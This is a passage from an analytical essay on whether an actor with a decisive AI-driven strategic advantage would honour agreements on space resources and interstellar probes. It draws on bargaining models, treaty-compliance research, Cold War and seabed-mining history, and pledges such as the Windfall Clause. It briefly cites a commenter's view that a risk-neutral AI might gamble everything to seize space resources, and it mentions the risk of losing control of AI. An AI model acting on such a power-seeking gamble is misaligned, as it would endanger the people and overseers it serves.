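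Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts more from one period to the next than the two sides together gain by avoiding a fight. An intelligence explosion could shift power that much. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to the essay, a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries could not then hold it to any treaty it had signed. Knowing this, they might attack before it developed superintelligence.

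The threat of such an attack gives a rising power a reason to limit itself early. In Fearon's model, it can gain by giving away or restricting some of its new strength, because its rivals then have less reason to strike first. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains to reduce this risk. A country on its way to a decisive lead might accept limits for the same reason, but limits that it could remove after winning would not reassure its rivals.

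### When repeated dealings are enough

Many agreements survive with no one to enforce them because the parties expect to deal with each other again. Game theory gives an exact condition for this. Suppose two parties decide in each round whether to keep an agreement, and if one cheats, the other stops cooperating for good. R, the reward, is what a party gets in each round while both keep the agreement. T, the temptation, is what it gets in the round when it cheats and the other has not yet reacted. P, the punishment, is what it gets in every later round. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit that arrives a round from now, so a more patient party has a higher δ.

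A party that always keeps the agreement gets R/(1 − δ) in total. A party that cheats gets T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 10, R = 5 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 5/9, so a patience of 0.56 is enough, which is a low requirement. A government that values next year's gains at 95% of this year's would keep the bargain even if its rivals needed eleven years to respond to a breach.

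The patience needed to keep the agreement rises quickly as the punishment gets milder. If the violator still gets 4 in every later round, it needs a patience of 0.83, and if it gets 4.9, it needs 0.98. At 5 or more, no amount of patience is enough, because the violator does at least as well under punishment as it did under the agreement. A decisive strategic advantage makes punishment this mild. A state that has outgrown the rest of the world, or moved its industry beyond other states' reach, may keep getting 9 or 10 whatever they do, so it could gain by cheating however much it values the future.

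### A bargain before anyone has won

If rivals cannot rely on the winner later, they might try to agree before they know who will win. Fin Moorhouse examines this in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks.) In his example, the United States and China both expect that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

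The logarithm (to base 10) of 10,000 is 4 and that of 1 is 0. If the American chance of winning is p, the race therefore has an expected utility of 4p for the United States and 4(1 − p) for China. Each side's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount of resources that it would find just as good as taking its chances:

United States: 10^(4p)

China: 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds, each side's certainty equivalent is 100 units. An even split of the 10,000 units would give each side 5,000, fifty times as much. In Moorhouse's terms, the surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received its certainty equivalent.

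| American chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Unless one side is certain to win, some deal is better for both sides than none, but the terms become very unequal as one side's chance of winning nears 100%. With a 99% chance, the United States would insist on about 91% of the resources. Both sides would accept an even split as long as neither had more than about a 92% chance of winning.

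Moorhouse also shows that the expected surplus shrinks with delay, whatever the odds are today. If both sides forecast rationally, the odds they might give next year must average out to today's odds, because otherwise they would already have changed their forecast. News can move the odds either way, but a move away from 50% reduces the surplus more than an equal move towards 50% increases it. Suppose the American chance is 90% today and is equally likely to be 81% or 99% next year. The surplus would rise to about 8,260 at 81% or fall to 879 at 99%, for an average of about 4,570, compared with 6,016 today. The side that is ahead may still want to hold out for a better share, but the other side can offer it enough of the surplus to make signing now worthwhile.

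All of this explains why both sides would sign, but not why the winner would keep its word. The deal resembles insurance, and people who never make a claim would usually rather have their premiums back. Insurers avoid this problem by collecting premiums in advance. Here the winner would have to give up resources afterwards, when nobody could force it to. Once the United States knew it had won, it could keep the bargain and get 5,000 units, or break it and get 10,000. Moorhouse accepts that a party confident of taking most of the resources would have a strong reason to defect.

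### How large a penalty would it take?

Moorhouse's numbers can illustrate how much risk would stop the winner from defecting, though he does not make this calculation himself. Suppose a winner that breaks an even split has a probability q of falling back to 1 unit. Keeping the deal gives it a utility of 3.70, the logarithm of 5,000. Breaking it gives an expected utility of 4(1 − q). The winner therefore does better by keeping the deal if q is more than about 7.5%.

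A winner with linear utility, which values the last unit as much as the first, is much harder to deter. It compares a certain 5,000 units with a gamble on 10,000, so it keeps the deal only if the risk is about 50%. Both results come from one formula:

q ≥ (u(T) − u(R))/(u(T) − u(P))

where u is the winner's utility, T is what it gets by cheating successfully, R is what the deal leaves it, and P is what it has left if the penalty falls. This has the same form as the condition for repeated games, with the chance of punishment in place of patience.

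The required risk depends heavily on how much the deal asks the winner to give up.

| Winner's share under the deal | Risk that deters a logarithmic winner | Risk that deters a linear winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% |

Whether the winner gains by keeping the bargain also depends on how severe the penalty is. If punishment left the winner with 1,000 units instead of 1, a winner with logarithmic utility would keep an even split only if the risk of punishment were at least 30%. If punishment left it with 5,000 units, it would be no worse off breaking the deal than keeping it, even if punishment were certain.

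An actor with a true decisive strategic advantage has by definition little to fear from anyone else, so others are unlikely to pose even a 7.5% risk to it. But it could still see a risk that large if it doubted its own chances. A leader that gave itself only a 92% chance of getting away with a breach would do better to wait, and few leaders could be much surer than that in a fast-moving contest. Such doubts would protect the agreement during the race but not for long afterwards.

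*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligence would raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. If breaking an agreement meant restarting such a race, those dangers alone might exceed 7.5%. They would deter a party from cheating before anyone had won. But a country that already had superintelligence safely under its control would have survived them, so they would give it no reason to share.

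After that point, the penalty would have to come from something the parties had set up earlier, such as a hardware lock or an AI system that enforces the terms against its own makers. Alternatively, the parties could prevent anyone from winning outright, for instance by growing at the same pace.

An end date makes the problem worse between near-equals. Moorhouse sees the appeal of short agreements, because neither side can be sure what it will want in twenty years. But if both know they will have to renegotiate, each may race to be the stronger one by then, and the original deal may collapse. MacAskill's suggestion that new space laws should lapse unless governments renew them faces this difficulty.

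### Would the two sides see it this way?

Moorhouse's model assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but states often don't. Fearon recounts that before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians by telling them how good its army was, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and revealing its plans might have made Japan lose the war.

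AI could make such disagreements worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can show roughly how much computing power a country has, but not which algorithms it is running, especially if companies keep their best models to themselves. Even so, if both sides have logarithmic utility, each could be 92% sure of winning and still prefer an even split to the race. If their utility were linear, no split would satisfy both once their estimated chances of winning added up to much more than 100%.

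A hidden lead is more worrying than an honest disagreement. A country that secretly knew it was about to win could sign an even split just to keep its rival calm, with no intention of honouring it. The rival therefore couldn't treat the signature as evidence that the country would keep the bargain.

The assumption about risk matters more than the one about odds. If both sides had linear utility and even odds, each would want about 5,000 units to give up the race, and any surplus would come only from avoiding the dangers of racing. The case for an early deal and the low penalty of 7.5% both depend on the parties caring much more about avoiding ruin than about going from half of everything to all of it.

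Most governments can reasonably be described as averse to risk. KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, led to a discussion of whether the United States could have used its first atom bombs to dominate the world. A commenter called Larks thought it would probably have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of global hegemony and a 50% chance of destruction. Larks added that an AI without this aversion to risk might accept such a gamble to gain everything it could reach in space.

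People can have linear goals too. Someone who wants comfort and safety has little use for a second galaxy, but someone who wants as many happy lives as possible will value two galaxies about twice as much as one. The actors who care most about distant space may therefore be the hardest to deter from taking it.

The model also treats each country as a single actor. Powell shows that a shift of power between factions inside a country can lead to an international war that would not have happened if each state had been a single actor. Internal shifts of power could also break a space agreement. A new president might abandon an agreement that a predecessor honoured. A company might gain enormously from a breach that left its country as a whole no better off, and by then it might be powerful enough to make the breach happen.

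A leader who broke a popular treaty might also lose power at home, through an election or a revolt. A 7.5% chance of that could be enough to deter the leader even if no foreign government could impose a penalty. But this works only if the leader still needs voters, officials and soldiers. Katzke and Futerman count damage to liberal democracy among the risks of a race to superintelligence, so the race might weaken this domestic check just when foreign governments could no longer punish a breach.

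### What each rule would cost the winner

An actor that broke the non-appropriation rule would immediately gain exclusive control of an asteroid, or of the best places to collect sunlight. It could use these to build more industry, which would make any later punishment milder.

Fearon describes a similar difficulty with territory. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands from Finland, and the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use them to press for more. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that if each gain shifts the balance of power only slightly, the stronger side can take a little at a time, and the other will never find it worth fighting over the next piece. In Powell's own version of the model, war seems to require a fairly large shift in power. If a war would destroy 20% of the stakes, a single concession would have to raise the recipient's chance of winning by about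 25 percentage points to lead to war. A leader that took asteroids one at a time might therefore never provoke a response.

How much the winner would give up by obeying depends on how lawyers read Article II. On the permissive reading, the winner might keep 99% of what it could have had by cheating, and then a 1% risk would deter even a linear winner, because the rule would restrain it so little. A strict reading that made the winner share what it extracted would be much closer to the even split, and the winner would need a far stronger reason to comply.

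The probe-launch limit is different because obeying it may only delay settlement. If nobody else can launch, the winner can settle the same galaxies later, except those that the expansion of the universe carries out of reach in the meantime. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that each year of delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of everything within reach. The loss reaches 1% only after 50 million years. These figures assume that the expansion of space keeps accelerating, as in the standard model of cosmology.

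Even a tiny benefit can outweigh such losses. Ord notes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it increased the spacecraft's speed or its chance of success by one part in five billion. Under the penalty formula, a linear winner would wait a year if launching early carried a one in five billion risk of losing everything, and a thousand years if the risk were one in five million. Almost any unsolved engineering problem would pose a larger risk than that, so waiting would often be in the winner's own interest even without sanctions.

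In absolute terms, the losses from delay seem to justify haste. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) starts from the fact that stars are already burning with nobody there to use their energy. If ten billion people could live around an average star, every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. With minds running on computers, the figure would be about 10²⁹. Somebody who counts each of those lives as a loss may find a year's delay appalling.

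Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. If the aim is to create as many good lives as possible, reducing the risk of extinction or similar catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, likewise judges delay by the share of humanity's potential it destroys, which is tiny. A winner that accepted Bostrom's premises would have good reason to wait until it was sure its probes would work and do what it wanted.

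Bostrom identifies one view on which speed matters more. People who care mainly about those already alive may want to settle space before they die of old age, or at least to develop technology that would keep them alive until then, and an ageing dictator might want this strongly.

Ordinary impatience is only a limited threat to the bargain. If an actor values each year 1% less than the year before, it loses 1% of the value for each year it waits, far more than Ord's figure. But it would also value a payoff a thousand years away at less than one twenty-thousandth of the same payoff today, and other large galaxies are millions of light years away, so it would hardly care about them. An actor patient enough to want distant galaxies would generally lose little by waiting. Impatience could still matter for nearby stars, which an impatient actor might want, and for launches made for prestige.

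The argument for waiting fails if the winner has rivals. Later probes can overtake earlier ones, as Sandberg found, but only if the actor that waited still has the resources to launch them. A leader that expected to lose its advantage, perhaps to a country that was catching up or to a faction at home, would want to send its probes while it still could. An actor whose dominance was complete and secure would therefore find the launch limit easiest to keep, although nobody could punish it for breaking the limit.

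The limit would be harder to keep if the consensus that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose gave others a lasting veto. If other countries withheld their consent indefinitely, the winner would lose every galaxy it could have settled. If they agreed only in return for half of the galaxies, the winner would lose as much as in an even split, and a linear winner would again comply only if it faced a 50% risk. The winner would give up far less under a ban for a fixed number of years. The end date might start a race between near-equals, but a dominant actor would have nobody to race against.

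## Have the strongest powers kept rules they could safely break?

In theory, a winner gains by keeping its bargain only in narrow circumstances. Real governments may behave better or worse than the theory predicts. History offers some evidence, because states have signed many treaties and a few of those states were for a time far stronger than the rest.

### What treaties change

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of what international treaties achieve, in PNAS. They gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Because the studies measured different things, from tariffs to child labour, they converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Co-author Mathieu Poirier answered "Not really" to the title question of a Nautilus interview,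 *Do International Treaties Work?*

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that only trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments intended. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the team found no measurable effect overall. Some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for the diplomatic credit and expected no penalty for ignoring it.

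Outside trade and finance, the team compared four ways of making states comply with treaties: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency, and enforcement such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement showed any promise. Treaties from smaller negotiating forums also seemed to do better, while those negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effect. The Outer Space Treaty came out of the United Nations, has more than a hundred parties, and relies on consultation and visits, so it resembles the treaties that did badly. Adding sanctions might help for now, but they would be useless against an actor with a decisive AI lead.

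Poirier and Hoffman also report a more hopeful result. Treaties had larger effects around signing than after ratification or entry into force, which suggests to them that negotiating a treaty changes governments more than the legal duty does. Such a change might survive the loss of sanctions. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change course, in which case the earlier decision would explain the effect attributed to the treaty.

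The review is weaker evidence about space than its headline suggests. A Z-statistic shows how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. To estimate a treaty's effect, researchers also need something to compare its members with, and no major space power has stayed outside the Outer Space Treaty.

### Easy rules and hard ones

Other scholars had counted violations and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They found that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement, and that most breaches come from vague wording or a lack of means. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that violations are rare but reject the optimistic conclusion. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes, and decides that rehearsals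 are a waste of money. She doesn't realize that the orchestras that rehearse less have switched to easier music. Similarly, states mostly choose to sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway.

"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" calls a treaty "deep" to the extent that it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In its example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if each side answers cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even if each side threatens to retaliate forever, the deepest cut they can sustain is about 37%. This limit assumes that each side's retaliation hurts the other. If one side were too weak to do much harm, only the shallowest treaty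 would hold.

Cold War arms control fits this pattern. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States was building none, and the second would have let total nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that later treaties cut much deeper, including one that reduced warheads by about 40%, but the Soviet system was collapsing at the time. When governments wanted deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also strengthened enforcement. The World Trade Organization authorises retaliation unless every member objects.

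A rule that imposed real constraints fared worse between the world wars. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships, and Japan, Italy and the United States all exceeded its limits. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons when the treaty allowed 33,000. American officials knew of or suspected some Japanese violations and did little about them.

The non-appropriation rule has so far been easy to follow. Between 1969 and 1972 the United States was the only country able to land people on the Moon, and it claimed none of it. Congress even passed a law stating that the flag the astronauts planted was not a claim of sovereignty. But the United States had no profitable use for lunar territory, and it kept the rocks its astronauts collected. To learn how a dominant actor might treat a rule that hurts its interests, one has to look at other kinds of advantage.

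### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb. This lead looks more like a decisive strategic advantage than any other in modern history, and the United States did not use it to attack the Soviet Union. The UN Charter had just outlawed aggressive war, but the United States could have used its Security Council veto to stop the UN from punishing it for a breach.

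In June 1946 the United States even offered to give up the bomb. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onward. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of all bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

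This was an example of the commitment problem. Baruch's sequence required the Soviet Union to give up its bomb project and trust the Americans to disarm later, while the Soviet sequence required the Americans to disarm and trust Stalin, who was already building a bomb, to stop. Historians still disagree about whether Baruch expected Moscow to accept. At most, the plan shows that a leading power may offer to bind itself on terms that keep it ahead until the last step.

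The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had atomic bombs, but whether that shows restraint depends on what an attack could have achieved. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry without forcing a surrender. Conscience also mattered. President Truman halted the atomic bombing after Nagasaki and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. But his scruples were never tested against the prospect of an easy, certain victory.

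### Leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only a few ground-based missile defences each, so that neither could hope to strike first and shoot down the missiles fired in return. It also banned defences based in space, like the interceptors the United States now plans for Golden Dome. *The long shadow of the nuclear age on space security governance* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats the ban as a recognition that even the intention to build such systems could undermine stability. At first the treaty required little sacrifice because missile defences worked badly. In 1976 the United States shut down the only site it had built, after a few months of operation.

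In the 1980s President Reagan wanted to deploy weapons in space that could shoot down missiles, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited this. His administration announced in 1985 that the treaty, read correctly, allowed tests of space-based defences that used new technology such as lasers. Senators objected that the Senate had not approved the treaty on that reading, and Congress withheld money for the tests. The Clinton administration returned to the older reading in 1993.

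By 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia's economy was about a thirtieth the size of America's. In December President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing the danger of missiles from terrorists and hostile smaller states. The United States left in June 2002, and the withdrawal did it almost no harm in the short run. Russia responded by abandoning a treaty on nuclear cuts that had never come into force, and only weeks earlier it had signed a new arms agreement with Washington.

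In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons that he said could get past American defences, and he blamed the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 for them. Russia could respond sixteen years later because it still had its arsenal and its weapons factories. A country whose missiles the leading power could already shoot down would not have that chance.

The same could easily happen to a space rule. States sign it when complying means giving up little, new technology then makes them give up more, the rival weakens, and the leader gives notice that it will withdraw. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice, during which a leader's industry in space would almost triple if it doubled every eight months.

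### Mining the seabed outside the treaty

The law of the deep seabed resembles the law of asteroids more closely. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind, bars states from claiming any of it, and lets companies mine there only under contract with the International Seabed Authority. The United States never joined the convention. Its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 disclaims sovereignty over the international seabed but allows the government to license American companies to mine there. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up such licences, and the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days. In an opinion article, *A Vancouver Company’s Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, James (2026) describes the policy as a way around UN protections.

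The applications moved forward in 2026. In June another firm, Deep Sea Minerals, passed an early stage in its bid to explore the Pacific seabed (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) later certified The Metals Company's application to explore, the first such certification since Trump returned to office, according to the Center for Biological Diversity (2026, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*). The center and a Hawaiian group sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents the public had a right to see. On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and commercial mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, 2026, *The Metals Company Hopes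 for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*).

The Seabed Authority has had little means of countering this. At a council meeting in July 2026, it again delayed its mining rules and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. Delay helps a government that wants to go ahead alone, which can argue that consensus will never come. A probe-launch limit that required broad consent would give a leader the same argument.

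Governments disagree about whether the United States is breaking a rule. Washington says that it never accepted the convention and that the freedom of the high seas includes mining. Many other governments reply that the common-heritage principle is customary law and binds everyone. The disagreement is much like the one over who owns resources from space. The United States is also acting without anything close to a decisive advantage. It trades with the countries that object and wants their cooperation on many other matters, but they have not stopped it so far.

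### Breach, exit and reinterpretation

None of these American policies was an open breach, in which a state violates a rule it accepts as binding. The seizure of the Black Hills came much closer. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, the United States guaranteed the hills to the Lakota and promised to take no more land without the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men. In 1874 an army expedition found gold there. The government tried to buy the hills, fought a war, cut off food rations, and in 1877 took the land with signatures from about a tenth of the men. A century later the US Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million, which the Lakota refused because they wanted the land.

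The most troubling precedent for a rule about asteroids is the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, in which the United States promised the Black Hills to the Lakota. The United States gave up little by keeping that promise until gold was found there in 1874. It took the land in 1877, and the Lakota had no way to penalize it for breaking the treaty.

In disputes with other states, strong powers usually offer a legal argument, even when they lose in court. The United States mined Nicaragua's harbours and armed rebels there, claiming to be defending Nicaragua's neighbours. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled both acts unlawful, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

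A state can reinterpret a treaty without giving other countries the warning and exit date that come with a lawful withdrawal, such as the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The Reagan administration's new reading of that treaty would have made its limits on space-based systems meaningless while leaving it in force. The Artemis Accords, whose language on extraction the Stimson Center calls "problematic", read Article II in a way that could do the same to its ban on appropriation. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that a clear violation would alarm other countries in time for them to act, but a leading actor could avoid a clear violation by reinterpreting the rules.

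### Why victors tie their own hands

The political scientist John Ikenberry thinks the strongest states have a selfish reason to accept limits. In *After Victory* (2001), he studied what the winners did after the wars that ended in 1815, 1919 and 1945, and after the Cold War. Roland (2003), reviewing the book, explains that it distinguishes orders based on a balance of power, on domination, and on constitution-like rules. Ikenberry prefers the last, which has "low returns to power and high returns to institutions". In such an order, a state gains less from being the strongest and more from working through the rules, so weaker states have less reason to resist it.

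According to this argument, a state that has just won a great war knows that its lead will shrink. It could use its full power while the lead lasts, but coercion takes resources and drives others to combine against it. So it offers them rules that also limit its own conduct. In return, they accept its leadership, and the rules still serve its interests after it has weakened. The United States after 1945 is the main example. Ikenberry, in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, adds that the Western alliances survived the end of the Soviet threat, contrary to the predictions of many realists, who explain world politics mainly by power.

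On this view, a very large lead is not an obstacle. In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, an exchange of letters between Jervis, Nau and Schweller about Ikenberry's book, Nau points out that Ikenberry expects such binding orders to be more likely when inequality is extreme and the states are democracies.

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, admires Ikenberry's *After Victory* but doubts that institutions limit a dominant state. He argues that an institution can't be both independent of the strongest state and able to bind it. If it can coerce weaker members, it does so as the strong state's instrument, and if it is truly independent, it has no power over the strong state. He also denies that the United States held back after the Cold War, since it enlarged NATO and sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans. He thinks its allies refrained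 from combining against it because they trusted its intentions, not because institutions protected them. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Security Council had declined to endorse, gave critics another example. Ikenberry (2019) reconsiders his argument in light of that war in *Reflections on After Victory*.

Ikenberry's argument relies on the victor's fear of decline, which an actor far ahead in AI might not share. His victor accepts rules to protect itself in case it later weakens, and it needs others' consent because ruling them by force would take too many resources. An actor that expected to stay ahead permanently would not need that protection, and machines might let it coerce others with few resources. The argument works better for a leader that is unsure whether its lead will last.

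### Restraint from within

Jervis accepts that institutions are too weak to stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break a rule, but he argues that institutions matter earlier, by shaping what those leaders want and what tools they have. Neither side used chemical weapons on the battlefield in Europe during the Second World War, partly because the armed forces disliked them and had neglected them for years. A ban on interstellar probes might work similarly if it kept governments from ever developing them. But an actor whose AI could design and build the missing equipment in months would soon make up for decades of neglect.

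Norms can also become part of how leaders see their own country. In December 1981, when the Soviet leadership was considering an invasion of Poland, the ideologist Mikhail Suslov argued that the country had done so much work for peace that it could not now change its position. Jervis cites this as a sign that even Soviet leaders felt bound by their earlier stance. But at the same meeting Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, warned that Western sanctions would be very burdensome, so we can't know how much influence Suslov's argument would have had on its own.

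Schweller complains that claims of this sort are almost impossible to refute, since a defender can always say that states would have broken more rules without the institution. He proposes a test: if habits and norms really take hold, states should stray from the rules less often over time, even as the power that set up the institution declines. The United States may be unlikely to form such habits. Jervis concedes that its power and its distance from other countries let it resist much of the influence that institutions have had on Europeans. A dominant actor with its industry in space would be even more insulated from that influence.

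Domestic courts can stop a government that no foreign state could. On 16 November 2026, a federal judge in Hawaii ruled that officials had violated the Endangered Species Act in preparing to lease seabed near American Samoa (Mangloña, *Federal judge rules against proposed deep-sea mining lease sale near American Samoa*). Later that month, a federal court reached a similar result for a planned sale off the Mariana Islands (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court*, 2026). But the administration kept going, and on 20 November *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reported that a company had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres of federal waters.

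These rulings concerned American waters and American wildlife law, which Congress can change. They did not enforce the international seabed regime, and an American statute also authorises the permits to mine outside that regime. Courts have also been reluctant to stop presidents from leaving treaties. When 32 members of the House of Representatives sued over the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, a federal judge dismissed the case. A realist would add that judges depend on officials to carry out their orders. American space law also favours mining, so a court that applied it faithfully might protect a miner against the international rule.

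A ruling group may also restrain itself because its members fear becoming the next victims. Davidson raised this possibility for a bloc that outgrows the rest of the world, and the Soviet leadership offers a small-scale example. Stalin's successors had lived in fear of him, and each of them was safer if losing power did not mean death. After they shot his police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in 1953, they stopped killing defeated rivals within the leadership. Khrushchev demoted the men who tried to overthrow him in 1957, and his colleagues sent him into retirement in 1964.

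But the same Soviet leaders sent tanks into Hungary in 1956. They showed restraint toward people who might one day have power over them, and the Hungarians never would. A coalition that controlled the Solar System's industry might likewise share asteroids fairly among its members while excluding everyone else. Even this limited restraint would weaken if AI meant that one faction no longer needed the others.

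### What past leaders still had to fear

Every one of these powers had something to fear from others. Truman had to worry about the Soviet army in Europe, and Bush about thousands of Russian warheads. The government that took the Black Hills had little to fear from the Lakota in the long run, but there were still other great powers. When a strong state kept a rule, nobody can tell how much of its restraint came from principle and how much from caution. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have much less reason for caution, so it would probably show less restraint than the historical record suggests.

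Fear has also driven states to break or leave rules. Bush cited the threat of missile attack to justify leaving the ABM Treaty, and American officials defend seabed mining as a way to depend less on China for minerals. An actor that nobody could threaten would have no such excuse and might feel less urgency. But it could still break rules for wealth, as the United States did when it took the Black Hills for gold, and an asteroid could be worth far more than that gold.

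## What are advance pledges by AI developers worth?

A company may reach the asteroids or build an interstellar probe before any state does, and the Outer Space Treaty applies to companies only through the governments that supervise them. A company could partly fill that gap by binding itself early, while it still has nothing to give up. None of the leading AI developers appears to have made a public pledge about space resources or interstellar probes. The closest existing pledges concern money and racing, and developers have already revised several of them.

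### Promising to share a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any enormous future profits. The amount would depend on a company's yearly profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. As with income tax, higher slices of profit would have higher rates.

| Slice of profits, as a share of gross world product | Part of that slice the company owes |
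|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing. A company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would owe about a tenth of them, and one with profits equal to half of gross world product would owe 44%. If the larger company valued every dollar equally, then under the penalty formula for a winner tempted to break a deal, it would prefer to pay only if breaking the contract carried at least a 44% risk of losing everything.

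The pledge is cheap to make early. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. With those earnings it would owe $488 billion a year, but the paper puts the expected cost, discounted to 2019, at only about $650 million. (At the paper's stated discount rate of 10%, it should be nearer $1 billion.) Directors could lawfully sign because the expected cost is so low. American courts judge a corporate gift by what it seemed likely to cost when the directors approved it, just as they judge share options that later make an executive a billionaire.

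The same calculation makes a company less willing to sign as its prospects improve. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that willingness to sign suggests a company does not expect a windfall soon. No leading developer is known to have signed.

Under the proposal, the company's contract would be with "distributors", organisations that receive the money and can sue for it. The contract would cover subsidiaries, and the proceeds of selling the AI would count as profit. But the company might still gain by breaking the contract. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law by a law student, argues that a developer on the verge of a windfall can either pay a tenth of its future profits for certain, or break the contract and face some chance of paying that much or less, plus legal fees. Until the windfall arrived, a judge might treat it as "remote speculation". English courts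 also rarely order a party to perform a contract when money would be an adequate remedy, and they won't do so if it would force the company to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith.

A promise about space might be easier to enforce in court. Money cannot bring back a probe, so a judge would have good reason to forbid the launch instead of awarding damages, but only if the case reached court before the launch.

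The Windfall Clause's profit trigger would work badly in space. A company could fill the asteroid belt with machines that only build more machines and report no profit, because the machines would make nothing for sale. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that signatories might keep profits low through unnecessary investment, but for a company expanding through the Solar System, that investment would be the whole purpose. A space pledge therefore needs a trigger based on a physical measure, such as energy or mass.

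### Promising to stop racing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI pledged to help avoid a race to AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

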